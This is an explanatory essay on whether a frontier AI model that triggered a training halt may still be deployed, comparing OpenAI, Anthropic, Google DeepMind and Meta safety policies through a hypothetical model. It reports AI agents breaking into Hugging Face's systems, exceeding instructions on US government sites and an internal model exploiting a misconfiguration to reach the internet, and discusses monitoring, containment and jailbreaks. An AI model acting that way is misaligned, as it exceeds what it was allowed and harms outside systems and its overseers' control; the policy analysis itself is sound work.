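# Whether an AI model that triggered a training halt may still be used by customers or governments

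## What does a training halt stop?

In August 2026, OpenAI paused part of its work on a new model, Astra, because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the highest danger level in its safety policy. OpenAI began selling the model in September.

A training halt is a complete or partial stop to further training of a frontier AI model (one of the most capable in existence) or its successors. Some company policies, laws and draft treaties set conditions under which a halt must start, but they often leave open what happens to the halted model. This is the model whose capability or behaviour triggered the halt, as it was when training stopped, and whoever holds it can still run it.

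### Making a model and running it

A model like the one behind ChatGPT is a very large collection of numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes them as the strengths of the connections between small processing units arranged in layers. Training adjusts these weights. The model produces an output, and an algorithm measures how far off it was and changes the weights slightly so that the next output is better.

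In pretraining, the first stage, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound through the model for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips at a single site in Texas for Astra, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

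After pretraining, developers refine the model for particular uses in a stage called post-training. The most relevant form here is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and the training process rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Computers can check answers in mathematics and programming, so the process can run at great scale in those fields. Developers typically alternate between rounds of post-training and testing, so a test can reveal a dangerous ability before the model is finished. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains in ability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. A halt that stopped only pretraining would therefore still allow substantial gains in ability.

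Inference is running a trained model to get outputs, and it doesn't change the model's weights. Customers pay for inference. *GPT‑6 Astra* (Willison, 2026) gives the launch price as $10 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $50 per million output tokens.

Running a model (inference) does not change its weights, so a developer can stop training a model and keep selling it for as long as it has the chips to run it. OpenAI plans to keep the August 2024 version of its GPT-4o model in service until January 2027. Anthropic served a March 2024 version of Claude Haiku 3 until April 2026, according to the dates in its *Model deprecations*. Models do not wear out, and Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) attributes their retirement to the cost and complexity of keeping them available, which rise roughly in line with the number of models. Developers often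 fine-tune a model after its release to keep it current, but they can sell it without doing so. Training also stops while use continues in ordinary commercial practice. From January 2027, OpenAI's customers will no longer be able to train their own variants of its models through its self-serve platform, but the variants they already have will run until OpenAI retires the underlying model.

Deployment means putting a model to use. In internal deployment, the company that built the model uses it, including for its own AI research. External deployment makes the model available to people outside the company, usually through an app or an API, which lets other firms' software send requests to the model. In both cases, the weights can stay on machines the developer controls. After an open-weight release, however, anyone can download the weights and run the model at home or in a rented data centre.

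### What sets off a halt

A halt trigger is the finding or event that a policy, law or agreement names as the reason to start a halt. Often it is the result of testing a model against a capability threshold that the developer set in advance. A capability threshold is a defined level of dangerous ability at which the developer's policy requires a response. A model meets OpenAI's highest threshold for cyberattacks, called Critical, if it can discover unknown security flaws and turn them into working attacks on many hardened systems without human intervention. It also meets the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

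Such tests may not give a clear answer in time. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI said only that it "cannot rule out" that the model met the threshold. It started the pause because of that doubt, and concluded that the model met the threshold only on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026).

A model's behavior can also trigger a halt, whether through an incident or another sign of misalignment, which means that a model acts against what its developers or users intended. In July 2026, OpenAI halted development after its agents, models that carry out tasks on their own with software tools, broke into the systems of the AI startup Hugging Face. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that OpenAI halted again in September, hours after disclosing that agents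 had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. According to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, an October Reuters story published by KSL, the company later attributed the halt instead to an internal research model that had exploited a misconfiguration to reach the internet.

It matters which account is right, because the model involved in an incident is not always the one whose training stops. OpenAI acknowledged that the two-week pause after the Hugging Face break-in covered some of Astra's training, although Astra took no part in the break-in. A halt may therefore stop the training of a successor when customers already use the model that misbehaved.

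The last possibility is a limit on computing power or pace. A treaty might forbid any training run above a set number of calculations, or let developers scale up by only so much each year. A developer that reaches the limit would stop, whether or not its model has done anything alarming. The companies prefer to call slower progress "pacing". They have signed a joint letter titled Pacing the Frontier, and Anthropic has asked for a lawful and verifiable way to coordinate, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*. The case for keeping a halted model off the market is weaker after a compute or pace limit than after a test that finds a dangerous capability, because reaching the limit is not evidence that the model is dangerous.

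A training halt can have more than one cause. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down.

### Seven decisions about one model

Suppose a developer has finished pretraining a hypothetical model, Heron, and is partway through reinforcement learning when a test shows that Heron can coach a person with no scientific training through a hard step in making a dangerous virus. The developer's policy lists that ability as a trigger for halting training, so the run stops, but at least seven decisions remain open.

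1. Further training of Heron. The developer can freeze the weights as they are. Or it can stop the runs that add ability and carry on with small ones that teach Heron to refuse questions about viruses. Teaching a model to refuse is itself training, so a complete halt also blocks one way of making Heron safer. OpenAI took the looser course in August, when it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and continued with smaller ones. Anthropic cut more finely still: Axios reported that it paused only the higher-risk environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises.

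2. Training of successors. The developer can stop work on Heron 2 as well, on the ground that a stronger model will probably have the same ability and more. Or it can treat the test result as a fact about Heron alone and start on Heron 2 the next morning. Heron might even help. A developer can train one model on the outputs of another, and OpenAI gave other models a significant role in supervising Astra's training, as Axios reported.

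3. Internal deployment. The developer's engineers may go on using Heron to write code, some of it for the next model, since hardly any of them want to make a virus. Or the developer can switch Heron off inside the company too. OpenAI's autumn halt reached this far: it resumed internal inference on its frontier models on 1 October, together with reinforcement learning, according to KSL. Outsiders know little about how companies use their own models, so they would struggle to check either answer.

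4. External deployment to the public. The developer can sell Heron with a safety classifier in front of it, a separate AI system that inspects requests and answers and blocks the ones about viruses. It can also keep Heron off the market. Publishing the weights is the one choice here that nobody can reverse, because there is no calling back a downloaded copy.

5. Access for vetted users. Vaccine laboratories may want exactly the ability that the classifier blocks. The developer can check who they are and let them in, or it can refuse everyone. OpenAI chose to admit a few, and it opened Astra's advanced cybersecurity work first to a small group of testers.

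6. Access for governments. A health ministry might want to test Heron before anyone else uses it. A defence ministry might want to use it. These are different requests, and the developer can grant the first and refuse the second, or grant both or neither, unless a law takes the choice away. What OpenAI announced in August was testing with government agencies.

7. Custody of the weights. The developer can leave the file where it is, encrypt it and cut the number of staff who can reach it, hand it to an outside custodian, or delete it. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run Heron and train it further, whatever the policy forbids. Theft would therefore undo all the other decisions at once, and it is no surprise that OpenAI listed stronger protection and encryption of weights among its first steps.

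The decisions are separate but not wholly independent. Deleting every copy of the weights ends every kind of use, and selling the full ability to the public leaves nothing extra to offer a vaccine laboratory. But most combinations are possible. One developer might stop all training, on Heron and any successor, and then sell Heron to any paying customer. Another might stop training Heron, lock its weights away and let nobody use it, but go straight on to train Heron 2. Both could announce a halt, although the first would have spread the dangerous ability widely and the second might be increasing it in a new model.

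### Halts, delays and withdrawals

News reports use "pause" for several different things. A training halt stops changes to the model's weights. A delayed release postpones outsiders' first access to a model, though training may continue during the delay or may already be finished. A withdrawal ends users' access to a model already in service.

A halt, a delay and a withdrawal can happen close together, which makes them easy to confuse. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a later version of Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar", in the words of its head of safety systems. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported this alongside the previous week's training pause. Holding back the model was a delay and the training pause was a halt, and either could have happened without the other. In August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra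 model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) had reported a pause in some internal activities, slower development of the model and a possible delay to its launch. Each of those was accurate, but a hurried reader could easily have concluded that all work on Astra had stopped. Anthropic also paused cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models. A pause in testing is not a halt, a delay or a withdrawal, though it may lead to any of them.

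Most withdrawals are routine and have nothing to do with danger. Some are only partial, as when OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 but kept it available to developers through the API, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. A company can also withdraw a model without deleting it. Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of every model it has released to the public for at least as long as the company exists, and it hopes to offer some old models again.

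Routine withdrawals are also slow. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, with an exception for safety or compliance concerns, and Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. A training halt does not automatically start either notice period. If customers are already using the model when its training stops, they can continue until someone separately decides to end their access.

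## When is it consistent to halt training and keep a model in use?

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that a developer stop work on any model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. The paper adds that requiring such a pause while still letting the developer deploy the model "would be inconsistent".

A developer can consistently halt training and keep a model in use unless the reason for the halt is also a reason against the use. A developer that halts because it found a serious flaw in the model should also withdraw it, but one that halts because it reached a legal limit on training can keep the model in use.

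METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out that taking a model off a public API ends misuse by customers, and that stopping internal use ends the risks of internal use. Stopping training leaves the weights in place, where someone can steal them. Whatever triggered the halt, this difference is a weak reason to be more careful about training than about use. A developer can switch off a service in an afternoon, but doing so does not undo an attack that a customer has already carried out.

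The training that produced a halted model has already happened. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) distinguish three powers a government might need: restricting training, post-training and inference. They write that once a dangerous system exists, governance has to concentrate on inference, and controls on training matter less.

### What each trigger is evidence of

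Take first a capability that people could misuse. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main safety policy, sets out the harm behind each capability threshold. At the Critical threshold for biology, the fear is that an expert could use the model to create a new pathogen as bad as the worst known ones and kill millions. At the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, it is that a lone actor could break into military or industrial systems. The halted model is already good enough for either. Selling it to strangers could therefore be more dangerous than training it for another month on a well-guarded cluster with no customers. Yet the response listed beside both thresholds is to "halt further development" until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. On its own, that would stop the safer of the two activities. (The framework separately requires safeguards before release.)

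Cybersecurity is a less clear case than biology, because a model that can find software flaws can also exploit them itself. OpenAI planned for two routes to harm from Astra, malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model, and noted that the second exists during internal development too. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face break-in, which took the second route, happened during safety testing. A model that knows about viruses usually needs a person with a laboratory to cause harm, although a model also meets the biological threshold if it can make a dangerous agent from start to finish once someone connects it to the equipment. Restricting who can use the model therefore deals with most of the biological danger, but in the cyber case the developer must also contain the model.

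When a model can speed up AI research, the main danger comes from its use inside the company that developed it. A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement if it is a superhuman research agent, or if it produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 (for example, in four weeks) and keeps that up for several months. The fear is that new abilities will arrive faster than anyone can check them. An ordinary subscriber can't cause this, because it takes the chips, training code and unpublished results that the developer has.

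Apollo Research, which studies the risks of advanced AI, describes the process as a loop in which a company uses a model to automate its research, the research yields a better model, and the company then uses that model for further research. The loop can run without the company selling any model. Companies often use new models for AI research before releasing them, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. Anthropic had its Claude Mythos Preview model available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues. Heavy internal use can also begin soon after training starts. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a commentary from September 2026, describes OpenAI running 10,000 agents at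 once on a model that had been in training for only days. Those agents were working on a mathematical problem, but a company could set up AI research in the same way.

For this trigger, halting the training of successors while still allowing internal use mostly postpones the danger. The halt does interrupt the loop, because a better design has little effect until someone trains a model with it. But researchers can keep using the existing model to produce designs, so the successor will start from further ahead when the halt ends.

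If the trigger is a sign of misalignment, whether the model has tools matters more than whether it is in training or in use, because a misaligned model needs some way to act. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused inference in its research clusters for runs that could execute code or reach the internet through tools. It already required monitoring of tool-using training and tests for its strongest models. On 7 August it extended this monitoring to all inference in which Astra used tools, and at launch it did the same for customers, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). Tool use is the right boundary for this trigger, and it covers both an agent that books flights for a customer and one that writes code for OpenAI. A model without tools has far fewer ways to act, but it is not completely safe, since METR lists persuasion among the ways a misaligned model might recruit human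 help.

Vetting users does little to reduce the risk from a misaligned model, because an honest hospital gets the same model that a criminal would. OpenAI's framework lists trust-based access only among its safeguards against malicious users. Its safeguards against a misaligned model, listed separately, rely on oversight, restricted permissions and evidence about the model's own behaviour.

Exceeding a compute or pace limit does not show whether a model is dangerous, since a rival's model trained just under the limit may be equally dangerous or equally harmless. Some of the strongest advocates of a halt would therefore leave existing models running. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would stop advances in dangerous capabilities while "preserving access to current, safe AI applications".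 The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, wants to delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Its plan includes a temporary worldwide pause on new training runs, probably enforced by checking that chips do only inference, according to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*. Such a check would make little sense unless people were still using existing models.

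However, MIRI's phrase includes the word "safe", and a limit can't guarantee safety. Governments might set the limit too high or agree on it too late. Under Barnett and colleagues' plan for a halt that comes only after substantial harm, governments might also have to restrict inference on existing models.

### Three positions on access

Alaga and Schuett take the strictest position, that the developer should withdraw the model. Under their scheme, the developer stops training, fine-tuning and deploying the model that failed. It also stops developing similar models and restricts access to any already on sale. It contains the failed model, for instance on machines cut off from any network, and protects the weights against theft. They intended this for rare cases, with a very high threshold, and the developer could resume once it had met set safety conditions. Lawfare, a publication on law and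 national security, calls theirs the most developed pause proposal. Alaga and Schuett also cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that companies should pause development after finding sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The survey statement did not mention models already on sale, so it supports a pause in development more directly than it supports withdrawal.

The best argument for withdrawal is its simplicity. Nobody has to judge whether a safety classifier is good enough or whether customers are who they say they are, and outsiders can check that public access has ended by trying to use the model. Withdrawal also ends the developer's income from the model, which gives it less reason to play down the test result, though it will still want the lost revenue back.

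But withdrawing one model doesn't prevent people from using others with similar abilities. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Trusted access for cyber* predicted that many cyber-capable models would soon be widely available, including open-weight ones. If so, withdrawal takes a tool away from defenders while attackers switch to another. OpenAI's framework includes a version of this argument, allowing the company to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model with weaker ones. OpenAI must acknowledge the change publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival.

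Alaga and Schuett answer this objection by proposing that the developer tell its competitors, who would then pause work on similar models too. This would work if everyone joined, but they concede that nobody can restrict access to a model whose weights are already public. Antitrust law is another obstacle, because according to Lawfare, a court that regarded a coordinated pause as a restriction of output would treat it as automatically illegal. The objection is weakest for the first model to reach a new ability, and it gets stronger as rivals catch up.

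Anthropic took the second position, access for vetted users only, in April 2026, when it gave Mythos Preview to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software through a programme called Project Glasswing. It said it hoped to offer such abilities to everyone once its safeguards were strong enough. The argument for vetted access is that a software flaw is much less useful to an attacker once people have installed a repair, so those who maintain browsers and power grids should have the model first to give them time to fix flaws. OpenAI likewise argued in August that such models should "help defenders identify and address vulnerabilities before attackers do".

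The argument for giving defenders a head start is weaker for biological threats, which can't be patched like software. OpenAI's framework notes that society has few safeguards against a new pathogen. A vaccine laboratory could benefit from a few extra months, but it couldn't protect a population as quickly as a browser maker can send out an update. Anthropic justified its planned access programme for biologists on other grounds, mainly faster biomedical research and new treatments.

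The strongest objection to vetted access is that everyone with a computer needs defending, and a short list of partners leaves most of them out. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) rejects the idea that anyone should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". OpenAI's alternative is still vetting, but on a far larger scale, with automated identity checks for thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. A small clinic's security contractor is more likely to get access this way, but so is a careful impostor, and each additional user is another account that someone could steal.

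The third position is to serve the model widely with safeguards, and both companies moved to it within months. In June, Anthropic released the same underlying model to the public as Claude Fable 5 and to vetted users as Claude Mythos 5. When a classifier detects a request to Fable about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a less capable fallback model answers it instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. OpenAI moved faster with Astra. At launch on 3 September, it gave access to organisations in its Daybreak Access programme and promised access to paying ChatGPT users and developers "in the coming days", Axios reported. The second and third positions can therefore be stages in one release.

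Wide use spreads a model's benefits well beyond the few organisations a company chooses. It also shows how the model behaves outside the laboratory, and OpenAI says it learns most by releasing systems carefully and improving them over time. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a 2026 essay on an AI Futures Project blog, argues that if only a company and a few officials can see what the best models do, the public will understand too late to respond, and very few people will hold most of the power. Access for selected partners would miss most of the benefit. The essay advises against delaying public release unless the company also slows development and its own internal use. By that reasoning, a halt that leaves the model on sale is better than one that withdraws it from the public while the company's own staff keep using it.

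Bostrom (2026) arrives at nearly the opposite order. Under many of the assumptions he tests, the best course is to move quickly to AGI (AI that can do most of what people can) and then pause briefly before full deployment. He reasons from the interests of individual people and compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He and *Beware delaying public deployment* disagree largely about when a disaster can still be prevented. According to that paper, a pause just before release probably comes too late, because a model used inside the company may already have shaped its successor's goals.

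The strongest objection to wide use is that if one safeguard fails, anyone who learns how to bypass it could gain the dangerous ability. Anthropic concedes that it is probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks, methods that reliably get a model to give help its safeguards are meant to block. It aims to make them take so much time and effort that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale.

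Learning from experience is also a poor way to manage these harms. OpenAI's framework tracks only dangers whose harm is immediate or can't be remedied once it begins. A company can learn a lot from repeated minor errors, such as mistaken refusals, but even one epidemic would be unacceptable. Even *Beware delaying public deployment* accepts that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term. It favours release partly because it rates the risk of catastrophe from Mythos-level models as quite low. That judgement may be correct, but it doesn't apply to a model that has just crossed a threshold for unprecedented threats.

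### One access rule under two triggers

In another version of the previous section's hypothetical, Heron's test result is different, and the developer halts all training of Heron and any successor. It then lets its own staff and 30 outside organisations that have shown expertise and good faith in the relevant field keep using Heron, but bars the public from using it.

Suppose the test showed that Heron can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems. The developer's staff use it to search their own code. The 30 organisations, which include a browser maker, a bank and an electricity company, start repairing the flaws it finds. Criminals can't use Heron unless they steal the weights or a partner's account. Heron might still act beyond its instructions, so the developer has to isolate and monitor it wherever it can use tools. With those precautions the rule is sensible, and the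 developer can relax it as the repairs spread.

The same rule is perverse if the test instead showed that Heron can do the work of a whole AI research department. The developer's staff still have access, along with the chips and code to build a successor and every reason to hurry. The 30 organisations now have to be experts in AI research, so many of them are rival developers. Their good faith hardly matters, because the loop can run without a malicious user. The rule shuts out accountants and schoolteachers, who could not have built a successor anyway and who lose their best chance to see what Heron can do. When the halt ends, the developer may have months of Heron's designs ready to train.

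The reverse rule would let the public use Heron behind a classifier that blocks advanced AI research, and forbid the developer's own researchers to use it. This makes reasonable sense if the research trigger caused the halt. *Beware delaying public deployment* recommends something close to it, that companies release a model able to automate AI research to the public before using it for such research themselves. The main difficulty is that rivals could also use Heron in their research or train their models on its answers, and the essay describes this acceleration as plausibly the biggest drawback of public release. The classifier would have to stop them, and Anthropic has only begun to attempt that kind of block. If the cyber trigger caused the halt, the reverse rule would be absurd, because a classifier that blocks only AI research would let anyone use Heron to attack a bank.

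A real model could set off both triggers. OpenAI's August tests of Astra found significant advances in both coding and cybersecurity, and AI research consists largely of coding. Neither rule would then be safe. The developer could limit Heron to security work by vetted defenders and bar its own researchers from using it, or it could withdraw the model.

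## How do company safety policies separate deployment from further training?

OpenAI sets a lower danger threshold for restricting a model's sale than for halting its training, as did Meta's 2025 policy. Under these policies, a model dangerous enough to halt training should already have been too dangerous to sell, unless the company judges its safeguards good enough. Astra reached customers through that exception.

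### OpenAI's two limits

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023, introduced separate limits on deployment and further development. OpenAI graded models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It planned to score each model with and without safeguards. OpenAI could deploy a model only if its score with safeguards was "medium" or below, and could develop it further only if that score was "high" or below.

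Under the rule, OpenAI could keep training a model that still scored high with its safeguards on, but couldn't sell it. If the model still scored critical, OpenAI could do neither. After a halt, OpenAI could resume training once safeguards brought the model down to high, but couldn't sell it until they brought it down to medium.

The 2023 text was less strict than this suggests. A note in brackets allowed "restricting deployment to trusted parties" to count as a safeguard, so a vetted-user programme might have brought a model's rating back to medium. Training that made the model safer could also continue during a halt. The text was stricter in one respect, because a forecast was enough to start a halt. In one of its worked examples, staff discover a better prompting technique, project that a model still in training will reach the critical level within six months, and stop training it until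 safeguards are in place.

The 2023 definitions also left out some internal uses of a model. Deployment meant releasing a technology "for external impact", and development meant work to enhance it, so neither term covered an engineer using a halted model to clean up payroll software.

OpenAI changed the method in April 2025. Version 2 keeps only two levels, High and Critical, and both describe what a model can do without safeguards. OpenAI stopped re-running capability tests on the safeguarded model, calling this a "flawed approach", and began to assess the safeguards separately. Before it deploys a High model, it must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also have security controls during development. For a Critical model, it needs safeguards against severe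 harm during development too, whether or not it plans a release.

The instruction to halt, quoted in the previous section, lasts until OpenAI has "specified" safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Read alone, this requires OpenAI only to write the standard down, but the framework elsewhere requires safeguards that actually minimise the risk during development. The better reading is therefore that OpenAI must both write the standard and meet it before training restarts. Version 2 of the framework doesn't contain a Critical standard. Its appendix lists example safeguards for High models, and OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. Astra apparently reached Critical before that update, so OpenAI had to judge its first Critical model without a published standard for that level.

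Version 2 also raised the threshold for a halt. In 2023, a model was Critical if it would enable anyone to create a known biological weapon. Version 2 places help for novices with known threats at High and reserves Critical for new threats and fully automated production. If Heron, the hypothetical model from the earlier sections, could coach an untrained person through every step of making a known virus, OpenAI would have had to stop training it under the 2023 policy until safeguards lowered its score. Under version 2, OpenAI could keep training it with High security controls.

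By contrast, the cybersecurity threshold became easier to meet. To be rated critical in 2023, a model had to find and exploit flaws "across all software projects". It now has to do so only in many hardened systems. The framework no longer covers persuasion. Self-replication, once grounds for a halt, is now a research topic that does not trigger one.

### Who makes the decision at OpenAI

An internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone they appoint, then decides what to do, including whether to accept any remaining risk. Leadership appoints the group's members and can act without it. A board committee can ask for reports, and the board can reverse a decision. So the same person decides whether training stops and whether the model goes on sale, and nobody outside the company has to approve either decision.

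This matters more because the test is imprecise. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on version 2, finds it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for the safeguards against misuse at High. Version 2 gives even less guidance for Critical. The commentary still presents misuse as fairly manageable, at least for models behind an API, because it expects small-scale misuse to come first and a company that notices it can withdraw the model. It is reasonable to hope for this with many cyberattacks, but not with an epidemic. It also depends on OpenAI withdrawing the model, which version 2 does not promise. If OpenAI finds evidence that its safeguards are failing, it commits only to checking the evidence and reviewing the safeguards.

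### What OpenAI has published since version 2

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, mainly to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It sorts cyber risk into three tiers, and the top tier repeats the Critical definition almost word for word, but the consequences differ. OpenAI does not deploy the model if the remaining risk is too high, and may approve further development, internal use and deployment together if the risk is acceptable. The section on safeguards contains no separate order to halt training. The order still applies through the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) said "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks when it announced the new document.

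OpenAI is working on a replacement for version 2 of its framework. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that the company thought the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI used the milder word "evolve" and said it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the current text. Version 3 does not appear to have been published by early December, but two later posts show where the framework may be heading.

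In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that the company should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that an activity is safe enough, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this "aspirational" and is working on a framework to formalize the practice. The proposal would be a large change from version 2, under which training continues until a model reaches Critical. A frontier run would instead stop unless OpenAI had made the case for continuing, however dangerous the model was. This would narrow, and might close, the gap between the limits on deployment and training.

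In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* grouped the company's safeguards under research, internal deployment and external deployment. It lists containment for models in research, alignment tests and close monitoring for models that staff use, and protection against both misuse and misalignment for models deployed externally. Treating internal deployment as a separate stage would address the case of the payroll engineer.

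### What Anthropic promised and then dropped

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, required a model that crossed a capability threshold to meet both a stricter deployment standard against misuse and a stricter security standard against theft of the weights. The same threshold triggered both standards, rather than a lower danger level for selling and a higher one for training. The security standard was the one that could stop training, on the reasoning that a developer that can't protect a model from theft shouldn't build another as strong or stronger.

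Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, if Anthropic could not provide the required safeguards at once, it could first use interim measures, such as blocking some answers or switching to a weaker model in one field, provided they gave the same assurance. If those measures fell short, it would withdraw the model and replace it with one below the threshold. If it could not secure the weights, it would delete them. It would not train equally or more capable models until it met the security standard.

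Anthropic's steps came closer than anything in OpenAI's framework to settling what happens to a halted model. Customers could keep using the model if interim measures were good enough, and would get a weaker one if they weren't. They would permanently lose access to the original if Anthropic couldn't protect it from theft.

Anthropic put the stricter safeguards in place in May 2025, at what it considered reasonable cost. According to Anthropic's version log (2026), the company amended the security standard that same month so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a foreign state. Anthropic may have had good reasons for the amendment, but it shows that a company can satisfy its own condition by changing it.

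Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the unilateral commitment to pause. The company now keeps two lists, one of measures it plans to take whatever its rivals do and a more ambitious one that it recommends to the whole industry (Anthropic, 2026). It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and a Risk Report every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances.

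Anthropic gave several reasons. Its tests had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't establish that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial didn't settle the matter, partly because stronger models had arrived by the time such trials ended. Anthropic also said that governments had moved slowly and turned towards competitiveness and growth, and that the safeguards for the next levels might be impossible for one company to implement alone. It cited a report in which RAND, a research organisation, said that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

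The last reason for dropping the pause is by far the best. If Anthropic could not meet the security standard alone, the old policy might have stopped its training indefinitely while others continued. It was better to replace the promise openly than to keep it in name only by writing an easier standard, an option Anthropic rejected as contrary to the policy's spirit.

The argument from ambiguity is weaker. Anthropic says that when it was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, it applied the safeguards anyway. It complains that uncertain results made it hard to persuade other companies and governments. That explains why the policy failed to win industry support, but not why Anthropic couldn't pause by itself.

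The timing also invites suspicion. On 10 February, two weeks before the change, Anthropic wrote that confidently ruling out one of its AI research thresholds was "becoming increasingly difficult". Crossing that threshold would have required a written case about misalignment rather than a pause, but the company was getting close to levels at which a pause was a real possibility. Anthropic said openly that it was restructuring the policy before it reached those levels. Anyone who had relied on its promise to stop could fairly object that the promise was only useful if it still applied when stopping would hurt the company.

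Later versions made smaller changes but did not restore the commitment. Version 3.1, in April, clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause development whenever it thinks appropriate. Anthropic later used this freedom to pause some training environments. Version 3.2 allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, to request outside review of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, effective from 26 May, revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons.

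Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from the public less than two months after version 3.0 of its safety policy dropped its promise to stop training. Holding one model back from general sale costs a company some revenue, but a promise to stop training is harder to keep alone because the company may lose its place among the leading developers.

### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind (2025) bases its policy on capability thresholds it calls Critical Capability Levels. It applies safeguards during ordinary development, before a model reaches one of these levels, and explicitly decides whether the risk is acceptable. A model that reaches a relevant level needs a safety case review before external launch, and for AI research abilities the company has extended these reviews to large-scale internal use. In April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels in some fields. The policy puts more weight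 on adding safeguards as a model improves than on a single point where training must stop.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 had the same two-step design as OpenAI's. If a model would significantly help someone carry out a catastrophic attack, Meta would not release it, but a core research team could keep working to reduce the risk. If the model would make such an attack possible when nothing else could, and Meta could not reduce the risk, the company would stop development but still allow a small number of experts to access the model.

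| Policy | Trigger | Effect on deployment | Effect on training | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Scores "high" with safeguards | Barred | May continue | Chief executive; board can overrule |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Scores "critical" with safeguards | Barred | Stops, except work that improves safety | Chief executive; board can overrule |
| OpenAI, version 2 | High capability | Allowed with sufficient safeguards | Continues with security controls | Chief executive, on advice; board can reverse |
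| OpenAI, version 2 | Critical capability | Allowed with sufficient safeguards | Halts until adequate safeguards exist | Chief executive, on advice; board can reverse |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Required safeguards not ready | Interim measures, then a weaker model | No equal or stronger model until security is adequate | Chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy |
| Anthropic, version 3.3 | Company's own assessment of risk | Planned safeguards | No unilateral commitment to pause | Anthropic; trust can request outside review |
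| Google DeepMind | Critical Capability Level | Safety case review before launch | Safeguards added during development | Internal governance bodies |
| Meta, 2025 | High risk | No release | Work to reduce risk continues | Meta's leadership |
| Meta, 2025 | Critical risk | No release | Stops | Meta's leadership |

### Can a halted model pass the deployment test?

OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Framework did not allow a model that had triggered a training halt to be deployed. The company could deploy a model only if its risk score with safeguards on was "medium" or lower, and could develop it further only if that score was "high" or lower. A model that scored "critical" therefore failed both tests. If better safeguards brought its score down to "high", training could resume, but the model still could not be deployed.

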